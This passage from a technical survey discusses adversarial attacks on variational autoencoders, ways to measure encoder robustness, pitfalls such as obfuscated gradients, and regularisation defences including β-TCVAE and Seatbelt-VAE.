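This corresponds to a distance of about 0.107 and an average KL divergence of ½ × 0.0115/0.01 ≈ 0.57. The KL divergence is about 350 times as large in the worst direction as in a random one.

The random perturbation moves the code by about one standard deviation. The decoder was trained on such codes and learned to return the right image for them. The adversarial perturbation moves the code by 20 standard deviations, far outside the range the decoder was trained on for this image. If the code has 32 components, W has at most 32 nonzero singular values. The remaining 752 perpendicular directions don't affect the code, and most of the random noise lies in them.

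Ordinary training can produce a singular value of 4. The KL term encourages each component in use to have a spread of about 1 over the whole dataset. If the images vary along some direction with a standard deviation of only 0.25, the encoder has to stretch it about fourfold to fill that range. A linear VAE can be solved exactly, and the factor is

√(v − 1/γ²)/v

where v is the variance of the images along that direction. For v = 0.25² and a decoder standard deviation of 1/γ = 0.025, this gives 3.98, and the encoder's σ comes out at 0.1, as in the example. An encoder that needs to record faint but informative differences between images has to amplify them. It also amplifies a perturbation that imitates one of these differences.

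Raising the KL weight β from 1 to 10 in this model lowers the factor only to 3.79 but increases σ to 0.32, so the KL divergence for the worst direction falls from about 200 to 18. Most of the reduction comes from the extra noise. At β = 100 the component no longer carries any information, so neither an attacker nor the decoder can use it.

### The pullback metric

A neural encoder is not linear, but near a given image its Jacobian plays the part of W. Khan and Storkey (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, extend the calculation to include the effect on σ. For a fixed draw of the noise η, the code is μ(x) + σ(x)·η, and a small δ moves it by approximately

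J_μδ + η·(J_σδ)

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. Squaring this and averaging over η removes the cross terms, because η has mean zero, and leaves

average squared movement ≈ δᵀGδ, with G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The pullback metric G measures the length of an input change by how far the code moves instead of how much the pixels change. Under an L2 budget, δᵀGδ is largest when δ lies along G's top eigenvector. If σ does not depend on the input, this is the direction v₁ used in Kuzina and colleagues' linear attack, and the eigenvalues of G are the squared singular values of J_μ. In the linear example, the largest eigenvalue is 16.

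Khan and Storkey computed this direction for VAEs with β = 1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA and took a single step along it, without PGD. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but the reconstructions changed greatly. The attack formula multiplies the step by the eigenvalue, so the steps of 0.52 and 0.74 are not L2 norms, and the same step produces a larger perturbation where the encoder is more sensitive.

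They then trained VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10. The largest eigenvalue of G fell as β rose. They also moved test images along the top five eigenvectors and measured the reconstruction error. Low-β models had large errors in all five directions, while high-β models needed larger steps to reach the same error. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a higher β, since equal steps meant larger perturbations for the low-β models.

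The fall in the largest eigenvalue could also come from a change in the scale of the codes. If an encoder halves all its codes and the decoder doubles them, the eigenvalue drops to a quarter but no reconstruction changes. Khan and Storkey also report a version that includes the decoder's Jacobian and so measures movement in the picture instead of in the code. Rescaling the codes does not affect this version. Its largest eigenvalue also fell as β rose, which is better evidence that the high-β models were less sensitive.

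Khan and Storkey's other score, the von Neumann entropy −Σλ log λ over the eigenvalues λ of G, is harder to interpret. They take a low value to mean that the encoder responds evenly in all directions, but a very sensitive encoder can also score low, because an eigenvalue of 16 contributes about −44. If the eigenvalues are first rescaled to add up to 1, the entropy is highest when they are all equal, so a high value would indicate an even response, the opposite of their reading.

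High β blurs reconstructions, so they also tried mixup, which trains a model on blends of its training examples. For two images x₁ and x₂ with codes z₁ and z₂, it forms

x_m = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ and z_m = a·z₁ + (1 − a)·z₂

with a random a between 0 and 1. An extra loss requires the encoder to map x_m to z_m and the decoder to map z_m back to x_m. This gives the model training examples between images and between codes, where the ordinary ELBO has none. Mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Khan and Storkey note that it doesn't guarantee that every gap is filled. It also constrains the encoder only along lines between pairs of images, and an attacker's best direction need not lie along any of them.

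The J_σ term may add little to this explanation. In Camuto and colleagues' maximum damage test, on 25 images per model, most of the damage came through the mean. They use this result to justify holding σ fixed in their theory, which bounds robustness using only the Jacobian of the mean. Khan and Storkey criticise earlier work for leaving σ out, and including it takes little extra work. In the linear example, though, doubling σ in one component would give a KL divergence of only 0.8, compared with 200 for the shift in the mean. An encoder like the SD-VAE's, with σ close to zero everywhere, leaves even less room for damage through σ.

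### Encoder smoothness and decoder smoothness

A mapping is smooth here if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. According to Willetts and colleagues, whether an attack on a VAE can succeed depends on whether a small change to the image can move the code a long way and whether a small change to the code can alter the reconstruction a lot. The first-order change in the reconstruction, J_D·J·δ, depends on the Jacobians of both the encoder (J) and the decoder (J_D), so a steep slope in either network can be enough for an attack to succeed.

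Suppose an encoder stretches one input direction fourfold into the first component of the code and copies a second direction unchanged into the second component. The decoder shrinks the first component to a quarter and enlarges the second tenfold. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker has these choices:

| Direction attacked | Movement of the code | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.5 |
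| Second | 0.5 | 5 |

An attacker targeting a classifier that takes the codes as input would probably choose the first direction, while one trying to spoil the reconstruction would choose the second. Making the encoder less sensitive to the first direction would not protect the reconstruction. The linear VAE is an extreme case, because its decoder almost exactly undoes the encoder's stretching. The perturbation that moved the code by 2 changes the reconstruction by only about 0.5, the size of the perturbation itself.

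Cemgil and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the encoder. They argue that the noise smooths the decoder during training, since the decoder has to return nearly the same image for all the codes drawn from one encoder distribution. If it does so with an error of at most E, its outputs for two such codes can differ by at most 2E. In a 32-component code with σ = 0.1, two draws for the same image are typically about 0.8 apart, so the decoder can't be very steep between them. With σ = 0.0007, they are only about 0.006 apart, and the same error E allows a slope more than 100 times as steep. This argument for a smooth decoder is therefore much weaker for the SD-VAE than for the small VAEs Cemgil and colleagues studied.

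Some of their CelebA examples support their view. In one attack on the baldness classifier, the perturbation had no visible structure, but the reconstruction showed a clearly different person with the features the attacker wanted. The code had evidently moved into a region that the decoder handles well. The reconstructions of the adversarial examples they looked at were almost always plausible faces. Khan and Storkey, by contrast, say that attacked codes land in regions of low or zero density, where the decoder's output is unconstrained. Both can happen. An attacker who wants the code to resemble a bald person's has a reason to move it towards real codes, while one who only wants to move it as far as possible does not.

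Gradient-based attacks can miss these weaknesses. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, describe autoencoders as ill-conditioned, meaning that they stretch some directions far more than others. Near-zero singular values in the weight matrices of intermediate layers can shrink the gradient before it reaches the pixels, so PGD stops at a perturbation much less damaging than the worst one. Their attack also uses gradients from intermediate layers, and it did more damage to several autoencoders than existing attacks did.

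In a linear network, a small gradient along a direction means that moving in that direction changes the code little. Real networks are nonlinear, so the code can barely change near the original image and then change quickly further out, still within the perturbation budget. The Jacobian at the original image does not capture this, so a damaging perturbation may exist even if the largest eigenvalue there is small.

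## How to measure whether an encoder is robust

A classifier passes a robustness test on an image if no perturbation within the budget changes the label it assigns. An autoencoder doesn't assign labels, so the tester has to decide how much change counts as a failure and whether to measure it in the code, the reconstruction or the output of a larger system. Researchers have chosen differently, and the same attack can look strong by one measure and weak by another. Nearly all the measures also depend on how well the tester searched for the perturbation δ.

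### Why a label test does not carry over

For a classifier, the margin around an image is the radius of the largest ball of perturbations that all leave the prediction unchanged. Camuto and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't work for a VAE because a reconstruction has continuous values, so any perturbation changes it slightly and every model would have a margin of zero. A VAE also samples its code, so two passes over the same image give different reconstructions even without an attack.

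Sampling can change the reconstruction a lot or a negligible amount. For a code with 32 components and a decoder that preserves distances, the reconstruction from a sampled code typically lies 0.1 × √32 ≈ 0.57 from the reconstruction of the mean code when σ = 0.1. The distance is about 1.8 when σ = 0.32, and 0.004 when σ = 0.0007, as in an autoencoder trained with a tiny KL weight. A tester who counts any change above 1 as damage would fail the model with σ = 0.32 before attacking it. A limit of 2 would allow for that model's typical variation, but an attacker could then change the low-noise model's output by 500 times its normal variation without the tester counting it as damage.

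### Distances between codes

The simplest number to report is the attacker's final loss, which is the value of the objective when the search stops. In a targeted latent attack, a high final loss could mean either that the model is robust or that the search stopped too early. Khan and Storkey complained in 2023 that comparing defences relied on looking at distorted images at different values of this loss. Their eigenvalue scores can be computed without an attack, but they apply only to very small perturbations.

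Kuzina and colleagues proposed in 2021 to measure how far the attack moves the code from its original position. Their measure Ω uses a symmetric KL divergence, the average of the KL divergences in both directions:

Ω = average of ½KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ q(z|x)) + ½KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x + δ))

The average runs over the attacked images and their perturbations. A larger Ω means the attack moved the codes further, so a robust encoder should have a small Ω. The formula doesn't involve the decoder, so Ω may be large even when the reconstruction hardly changes.

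Both Ω and the final loss of the latent attack depend on how noisy the codes are, because a KL divergence between Gaussians divides the squared gap between the means by σ². Adding noise therefore lowers both. The lower final loss makes the model look easier to attack, since the attacker seems to have come close to the target, but the lower Ω makes it look more robust, since the attacker seems to have stayed close to the original.

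The size of this effect can be calculated for a linear VAE, where the variance of the means over the dataset and σ² add up to 1 for each component in use. If an attack succeeds perfectly, so that x + δ has exactly the code distribution of a randomly chosen target, the squared gap between the two means is 2(1 − σ²) on average, and the component contributes (1 − σ²)/σ² to Ω. This contribution is 99 at σ = 0.1 (β = 1 in the earlier linear example) and 9 at σ = 0.32 (β = 10). The model with β = 10 therefore looks eleven times as robust, even though the attack succeeds completely on both models.

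### Comparing the pictures

The log-likelihood of the target, log p(y|z), shows whether a targeted attack reached its goal. It is high when the decoder, given the code z of x + δ, makes the target y probable. It detects little other damage, because an attack can turn a portrait into noise without making y any more probable.

Camuto and colleagues use the likelihood of the original image instead. They compute log p(x|z) with the clean code and with the attacked code, and report the change as a fraction of the clean value. With a Gaussian decoder of variance 1/γ², log p(x|z) is the squared reconstruction error multiplied by −γ²/2, plus a constant that depends on γ. Two models that return identical pictures can therefore get different scores if their values of γ differ. The fraction also becomes unstable when the clean value is close to zero, which can happen with continuous pixel values.

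Kuzina and colleagues compare pictures with MS-SSIM, a similarity index that looks at brightness, contrast and structure at several resolutions. A score of 1 means that the pictures are identical. They compute it for three pairs:

| Pictures compared | Score in a successful attack | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| x and x + δ | High | Checks that the perturbation is hard to see |
| Reconstructions of x and x + δ | Low | Measures the damage |
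| Reconstructions of y and x + δ | High | Measures success in reaching the target |

An untargeted attack has no y, so only the top two rows apply to it. These scores are easier to interpret than Ω, but they need a baseline. Two portraits with centred faces share much of their structure, so their similarity may be well above zero without any attack. Kuzina and colleagues don't give this baseline, which makes it hard to tell how much of a target similarity of, say, 0.5 comes from the attack.

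Pixel distances and MS-SSIM both need a reference image, and the score depends on which one is used. Khan and Storkey measured the error between the original image and the reconstruction of the perturbed one. This error includes the blur that a high-β model adds to every image. Comparing the reconstructions of the original and perturbed images removes this blur from the score, but it would make a decoder that returned the same image for every input look perfectly robust.

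### (r, m)-robustness and its margin

Camuto and colleagues wanted a criterion that allows for both continuous outputs and random codes. A VAE is (r, m)-robust to a perturbation δ of the image x if

P(‖D(z) − D(μ(x))‖₂ ≤ r) > m, with z drawn from the encoder's distribution for x + δ

The reconstruction of the perturbed image x + δ must lie within a distance r of the reconstruction of the clean image x, with probability above m. Camuto and colleagues mostly set m = 0.5, so a good reconstruction only has to be more likely than a bad one. The robustness margin at x is the largest R for which this criterion holds for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R. Averaging the margin over a dataset gives one number for the model, but a model with a high average can still have almost no margin on a few images.

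*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) uses the same criterion, except that it compares D(z) with the reconstruction of a code drawn at random for the clean image instead of the reconstruction of the mean code. This doubles the variance from sampling. In the example with 32 components and σ = 0.1, an unperturbed image meets the criterion for r = 0.7 with a probability of about 97% under the definition of Camuto and colleagues, but only about 17% under that of Barrett and colleagues. Margins from the two papers are therefore comparable only if r is much larger than the sampling noise.

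The tester has to choose r large enough that the clean image passes. Camuto and colleagues derive the condition

r > √(2·Σ σₖ²‖dₖ‖²), summed over the components k of the code

where dₖ is the kth column of the decoder's Jacobian and the σₖ are small. They call this condition necessary, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. With a single component, half of all draws fall within 0.67 standard deviations of the mean, and the formula asks for 1.41. Their experiments confirm that the smallest usable r grows with the encoder's noise. If β is too high, the reconstructions vary so much that the clean image fails the criterion at the chosen r, and the model has no margin at all.

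A large r can make the criterion almost meaningless. Camuto and colleagues use r = 4 on MNIST, which corresponds to a typical change per pixel of 36 out of 255 brightness steps. Barrett and colleagues use r = 8 in several MNIST experiments, or 73 steps per pixel. An MNIST digit has an L2 norm of only about 9, so a model could lose most of the digit and still pass. The choice of m = 0.5 is also lenient. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time and the attacker can submit the image twice, the chance of at least one success is 64%.

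Nobody can check every δ, so both groups estimate the margin with maximum damage attacks. The tester begins with a large radius, such as 10, and runs several attacks from random starting points. For each perturbation found, the tester draws many codes and calculates the proportion of reconstructions that fall within r. If this proportion is above m for every attack, the current radius is the estimate. Otherwise the tester reduces the radius by a fixed step and tries again.

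Suppose the search moves in steps of 0.5 and returns 3. An attack must have succeeded at 3.5, so the true margin is at most 3.5, but it could be much less than 3. Barrett and colleagues state that reading the result as a real margin assumes a perfect optimiser and unlimited samples from the encoder. With 100 samples, a proportion near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The search also stops at the first radius where all the attacks fail, even if they failed by chance and attacks at a smaller radius would have succeeded. Testing a few smaller radii as well helps guard against this and takes little extra computation.

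Camuto and colleagues checked the estimated margin on five networks and 25 inputs, and found that larger margins went with smaller losses in the likelihood of the original image under attack. This agreement is reassuring, but both numbers come from the maximum damage attack, so neither would reveal a weakness that the attack misses. For specially trained VAEs, Barrett and colleagues prove lower bounds on the margin that hold against any attack.

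### Accuracy and generated images

When another system uses the codes, the obvious measure is how well that system still works. For a classifier trained on the codes, this is its accuracy on perturbed images, which Willetts and colleagues measured on SVHN. Accuracy has a natural threshold and a clear practical meaning, but it applies only to one classifier and one set of labels. A perturbation that changes a face into another person's would not affect a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Accuracy also can't distinguish between two encoders once both reach 0%, even if one needed a much larger perturbation to get there.

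For image generators, Lee and colleagues evaluate the final pictures with FID and CLIP similarity. FID is the distance between two Gaussians, each fitted to the features that a pretrained network extracts from one set of images. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so the similarity of two vectors indicates how well a picture matches a prompt or another picture. In their editing test, they compare the edits of protected photographs with the original generation results.

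FID compares whole sets of images, so it can miss errors in individual pictures. If an attack made an editor swap results between pairs of users, everyone would get the wrong picture, but the set of edits would be unchanged and the FID would be zero. FID is also above zero for two sets of clean edits made with different random noise, so a tester should measure that baseline too, or use the same noise for the clean and the perturbed image.

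CLIP similarity can be measured for single pictures, but it mostly reflects their general content. An edit that shows a different woman in the same red coat may match the prompt just as well. When Lee and colleagues test Nightshade, which poisons training data, they count an attack as successful if the generated picture's similarity to its prompt is below 0.25. An attack that lowers the score from 0.26 to 0.24 would then count as successful, but one that lowers it from 0.33 to 0.26 would not. Reporting the scores themselves, and the share of a clean model's pictures that score below 0.25, would avoid this problem.

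Both measures evaluate the whole generator, not just the encoder. If the denoiser tolerates a distorted code, or a strong prompt overrides most of the source image, the edit may look fine even though the attack moved the code a long way. A good score therefore doesn't show that the encoder would be robust with other generators, prompts or settings.

### Where the measures disagree

Kuzina and colleagues applied Ω and the similarity scores to the same attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, they trained VAEs with different values of β and computed 500 targeted perturbations, one for each pairing of 50 starting images with 10 targets. Ω improved as β rose, which would suggest a more robust encoder. But the reconstructions of the perturbed images still resembled the targets more than the originals, and the attacker didn't need more visible perturbations. Untargeted attacks gave a similar result.

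The codes become noisier as β increases, which probably explains part of the contradiction. The average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior fell from 15.1 at β = 1 to 3.9 at β = 10. When the distributions for all inputs are close to the prior, they are also close to one another. An attack can then reach its target with only a small increase in Ω, as in the linear example.

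Their attack on NVAE, the VAE with many layers of codes, produced a disagreement in the other direction. They used 15 CelebA faces with three targets each and varied how many of the top layers the attack tried to match:

| Layers attacked | Ω | Similarity of x and x + δ | Similarity of the reconstructions of x and x + δ | Similarity of the reconstructions of y and x + δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
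| 2 | 281 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 328 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The attack on eight layers moved the reconstruction less towards the target than the attack on one layer did, even though its Ω was three times as high and by far the highest of all the attacks. Similarity to the target fell from 0.51 to 0.42, and the reconstruction stayed closer to the original, which it resembled slightly more than the target. The attack on two layers came closest to the target, although its Ω was barely higher than the one-layer attack's.

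Part of the rise in Ω may come from summing over more layers. The KL divergence for several layers has one term per layer, and the paper's formulas suggest that Ω covers only the layers under attack. Attacking eight layers would then give a larger total than attacking one, even if no single layer moved further.

The larger Ω could still matter to someone who uses only the codes, if the system reads the lower layers, but it is misleading for someone who looks at the reconstructions. The earlier scores for DRAW showed a similar problem, since they differed greatly between latent and output attacks. A tester should choose the main measure before seeing the results, based on what the system does with the code.

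### Converting budgets

Robustness figures are also hard to compare because papers limit δ in different ways. For an input with d pixel values, the L2 norm of a perturbation lies between its L∞ norm and √d times its L∞ norm. It reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the same amount. Dividing an L2 norm by √d gives the typical change per value, more precisely the root mean square. For pixel values from 0 to 1, some common budgets work out as follows:

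| Budget | Image | Largest L2 norm | Typical change per value at that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 3 | 28 × 28, grey | 3 | 27/255 |
| L2 of 3 | 256 × 256, colour | 3 | 1.7/255 |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 28 × 28, grey | 0.88 | 8/255 |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 256 × 256, colour | 13.9 | 8/255 |
| L∞ of 8/255 | 512 × 512, colour | 27.8 | 8/255 |

Barrett and colleagues illustrate an attack on MNIST with an L2 budget of 3, and Lee and colleagues train on 256 × 256 colour images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The second budget is more than four times as large when measured by L2 norm, but less than a third as large when measured by change per pixel value. Neither comparison shows which model is more robust, because the images, networks and measures of damage also differ.

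The conversion doesn't make the two budgets equivalent even on the same image, because an L2 budget also allows large changes to a few pixels. An encoder that passes under L∞ may therefore fail under L2. To compare two defences, a tester has to attack both on the same images, at the same resolution and under the same norm. The tester should also set the budget as a hard limit. Barrett and colleagues replaced the penalty λ‖δ‖ with such a limit because the same λ can lead to perturbations of different sizes on different models.

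### Running the test

The tester should use an adaptive attack, which is one computed on the defended model itself. Perturbations computed on the original encoder may fail on a retrained encoder only because the two have different gradients. The attack also has to include everything the defence adds, such as a filter in front of the encoder or a step that corrects the latent code afterwards.

If the output is random, the gradient depends on the noise drawn, and another draw may give a gradient in a different direction. The attacker wants to increase the average damage, so each step should use the gradient averaged over many draws. Averaging 20 draws cuts the random error by a factor of about 4.5. The tester should then measure the damage on fresh draws, because the search may have fitted δ to the ones it used. Averaging is unnecessary when attacking the encoder's mean alone or the SD-VAE's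 reconstruction, since the SD-VAE's codes hardly vary, but an attack through the denoiser needs it.

PGD can end at different perturbations from different starting points, so the tester should restart it several times. Trying several objectives is just as important, because an encoder trained against one may have learned to resist only that one. The objectives would include at least a latent attack and a maximum damage attack, preferably with a targeted version of each. The result for each image should be the worst damage any attack achieved. If one attack breaks half the images and another breaks the other half, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both breaks every image.

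Testing at a single budget also gives too little information. Raising the budget step by step until the attack succeeds produces a curve, from which readers can take the value for the budget they care about. A targeted attack always succeeds eventually, because once the budget is as large as the difference between y and x, the attacker can choose δ = y − x and turn the input into the target. For an untargeted attack, the damage from replacing x with another image from the dataset can serve as the reference.

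An evaluation should report results on clean images alongside the attack results, because a model that outputs the same grey square for every input resists every attack. Kuzina and colleagues report that raising β from 1 to 10 increased the negative log-likelihood of test images from 233.9 to 250.6, where lower is better. An evaluation also needs more than one quality score, because scores can disagree. On photographs from the COCO dataset, the hardened encoder of Lee and colleagues improved FID from 8.79 to 7.92 and PSNR, a measure of pixel error, from 23.68 to 24.46, but the perceptual distance LPIPS got slightly worse, rising from 0.14 to 0.15.

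### When a stuck search looks like robustness

PGD needs a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 brightness levels before encoding. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD never moves δ from its starting point, and the tester records hardly any damage. Yet the levels are 17/255 apart, so every value is within 8.5/255 of a rounding threshold. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can push most values to the next level, which changes the encoder's input by 17/255, more than twice the budget. The attacker only has to treat the derivative of the rounding step as 1 when computing gradients.

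Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem and showed how common it was. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defence's own paper had set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients:

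- It can shatter them, by including a step that has no derivative or a wrong one, as rounding does.
- It can make them random, by changing the network or the input at random on each pass.
- It can make them explode or vanish, by running a network many times in a row and feeding each output into the next pass.

Each of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients probably has a counterpart in defences for autoencoders. Compressing an image before encoding it involves rounding, sampling a VAE's codes makes the gradients random, and correcting the code over many steps creates a long chain of computations. A defence with one of these features may still work, but a plain PGD attack gives little evidence of whether it does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* presents attack techniques for all three. Obfuscated gradients can also occur without any defence, as they did in the ill-conditioned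 autoencoders that Ramanaik and colleagues attacked.

Some checks can reveal that an attack's search is stuck. PGD should do much more damage than random noise of the same size, and more steps should not make the attack weaker. If perturbations computed on the undefended encoder harm the defended one more than PGD run directly on it does, the search has missed stronger perturbations. The most conclusive check is a targeted attack with a budget large enough to allow δ = y − x, which turns the input x into the target y. If that attack fails, the optimiser must be at fault.

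A model can pass all these checks and still fail against a stronger attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each must be tuned to its defence. Barrett and colleagues note that promising defences for other kinds of models later failed against stronger attacks, and suspect that existing VAE defences could too. When a paper reports that its encoder resisted PGD, readers should therefore check how its authors adapted the attack to the defence and what budget they finally needed to break it.

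## Regularising the distribution of codes

The first papers on attacking VAEs proposed no defence. In 2019, Willetts and colleagues proposed one that keeps the ELBO but puts more weight on the part that controls how codes spread out over the dataset. The new objective doesn't directly limit the encoder's Jacobian. They considered regularising the network weights instead, but thought the effect on the whole model would be hard to calibrate. The most effective attacks they knew of targeted the codes, so they started by regularising those.

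### What a higher β does

The simplest way to reshape the codes is to train a β-VAE with β above 1. A higher β pulls every image's code distribution towards the prior, so the distributions of different images overlap more. If two images have means 1 apart in a single component, their distributions share less than a millionth of their probability at σ = 0.1 and about 32% at σ = 0.5. With more overlap, training tends to place similar images close together.

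Overlap is useful only if it is local. An image should share codes with its near neighbours, not with the whole dataset. A β-VAE doesn't make this distinction, and at a high enough β every image has the same code distribution and the decoder learns nothing from it. Li and colleagues measured the cost on an autoencoder for 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures, changing only the KL weight:

| β | Encoder variance σ² | PSNR of reconstructions | FID of generated pictures |
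|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 27.12 | 23.12 |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 26.71 | 22.87 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 25.45 | 23.18 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 25.08 | 23.31 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 22.29 | 27.54 |

PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error. Raising β from 10⁻⁶ to 1 increases that error by nearly half, and raising β to 8 triples it. At β = 8 the variance is close to the prior's value of 1, so a typical component carries almost no information about the image.

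This loss of quality may bring little protection. When Kuzina and colleagues raised β, the attacked codes stayed closer to the originals, but the reconstructions still resembled the attacker's targets.

### Total correlation

The KL term, averaged over the dataset, splits into three parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between images and codes, which measures how much a code reveals about its image. The sum at the end compares the overall distribution of each component with the prior. TC is the total correlation,

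TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)·q(z₂)·…)

where q(z) is the aggregate posterior. The total correlation is zero when the components of the code are independent of one another across the dataset.

A β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, so it also penalises the information that the decoder needs for an accurate picture. The β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, maximises

ELBO − (β − 1)·TC(z)

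and leaves the price of information unchanged. It can therefore use a larger β before the reconstructions deteriorate.

Willetts and colleagues argue that a gap in the aggregate posterior is usually a form of dependence between components, so making the components independent should make an attack harder. If two-component codes form a ring around the origin, for example, each component can be near zero, but both are never near zero together. Making them independent fills the hole in the middle, where an attacker could otherwise find codes that the decoder was not trained on.

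The argument has exceptions. Four equally full clusters at the corners of a square have independent components but still have gaps between them. Willetts and colleagues acknowledge that gaps along the axes can survive. An encoder can also lower its total correlation without becoming harder to attack. For example, two Gaussian components with a correlation of 0.9 have a total correlation of 0.83. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees reduces this to zero without changing the distances between them or, if σ is the same in both components, their overlap.

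The better evidence comes from training on CelebA with β = 10, where the noise of the β-VAE settled at one level for nearly all images, while that of the β-TCVAE often exceeded that level. Willetts and colleagues also ran 1,000 latent attacks per setting on β-TCVAEs trained on dSprites (simple shapes), Chairs (rendered chairs) and 3D Faces. Raising β above 1 greatly increased the attacker's final loss on all three datasets, though in many cases the loss fell again when β was too large.

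Researchers designed the β-TCVAE to produce disentangled codes, in which each component represents one property, such as rotation. Disentanglement does not seem to be why the model resists attacks, since Willetts and colleagues found no simple relation between a standard disentanglement score and the attacker's loss.

The penalty is awkward to compute because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. Training estimates it from one batch at a time, and with small batches the β-TCVAE behaves much like a β-VAE. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024 small images, but Li and colleagues could fit only 64 images of 256 × 256 pixels on their eight graphics cards. An autoencoder for a modern generator might therefore need much more memory to benefit from the method.

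### Seatbelt-VAE

Penalising total correlation still reduces image quality somewhat. Willetts and colleagues hoped to recover the lost quality by using several layers of codes, because hierarchical VAEs reconstruct images more accurately without making the encoder less noisy.

Their first attempt used the plain chain, in which the decoder reads only the bottom layer. Adding the total correlation penalty to this model did not bring the robustness seen in single-layer models, perhaps because an attacker only has to control that one layer. Another weakness of chains, which they discuss as a training problem, may also have contributed. The upper layers can stop carrying information, so that the bottom layer works as an ordinary VAE and a penalty on the unused top layer has no effect.

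In a Seatbelt-VAE the decoder reads every layer. With two layers, the model works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a distribution for the bottom code z¹ from the image and draws a sample.
2. It computes a distribution for the top code z² from the image and z¹, and draws a sample from that.
3. The decoder combines z¹ and z² into a picture.

The training objective is the ELBO for all the layers minus (β − 1)·TC(z²), so the extra penalty applies only to the top layer. With a single layer, the model is a β-TCVAE. In the blog post *Improving VAEs’ Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Willetts explains that the name refers to the extra straps that make a seatbelt safer.

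The penalised part of the code can be very small. The four-layer models for Chairs and 3D Faces have 48, 24, 12 and 6 components from bottom to top, so β acts directly on only the top 6 of the 90. The decoder also uses the other 84, and the overlap argument does not explain why those should become harder to attack as β rises.

### The attacks on Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues attacked models trained on Chairs, 3D Faces and CelebA. For each dataset they drew 10 pairs of a starting image and a target, and for each pair they tried 50 values of λ, the weight on the size of the perturbation. This gave 500 attacks of each of three types on every model. The first type matched the code distributions by KL divergence, the second matched them by Wasserstein distance, and the third made the target as probable as possible under the decoder.

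In their CelebA example, the attacker alters a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman so that the model will reconstruct it as the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The standard VAE produced a face much like Wintour's. The β-TCVAE produced a poor image that resembled neither person, and the Seatbelt-VAE still produced Jackman. The Seatbelt-VAE's reconstruction of the unaltered photograph was also clearer than the β-TCVAE's.

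On Chairs and 3D Faces, the attacker's loss in the KL attack grew by a factor of about 10⁷ as β increased to its largest values. The negative log-likelihood of the target picture, which rises as the attack falls further short of its goal, only doubled. The Seatbelt-VAE resisted all three types of attack better than the β-TCVAE, which was more robust than the standard VAE.

Willetts and colleagues also compared the three models in their test of classifiers that read the codes, using λ = 1. Accuracy before and after the attack was:

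| Dataset | VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.69 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.39 |

The penalty clearly helped on both datasets, but the benefit of the extra layers was uneven. On SVHN the attack lowered the β-TCVAE's accuracy by 0.23 and the Seatbelt-VAE's by 0.21, so most of the Seatbelt-VAE's lead under attack comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 the two models had almost the same clean accuracy, both below the standard VAE's, but the attack lowered the Seatbelt-VAE's accuracy by only 0.09, compared with 0.23 for the β-TCVAE.

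### Robustness or a failed search

In the CelebA example, the perturbation for the Seatbelt-VAE stayed small. Willetts and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, arguing that the optimiser "never drifts far from the initial input" because the attacker could not make the reconstruction more like the target. However, the perturbation would also stay small if the search had got stuck.

One way to tell the difference is to check whether the search can find δ = y − x, which turns x into y and leaves only the penalty λ‖y − x‖ in the loss. With the smallest λ, 2⁻²⁰, that penalty is about 0.0001 even if the two images are 100 apart. A search that uses this λ and stops near x with a high loss has therefore missed a far better solution. That solution is harmless in practice because the change is visible, but an optimiser that misses it may also have missed dangerous perturbations closer to x.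 Willetts and colleagues average the loss over all values of λ, so their curves do not show how often this happened.

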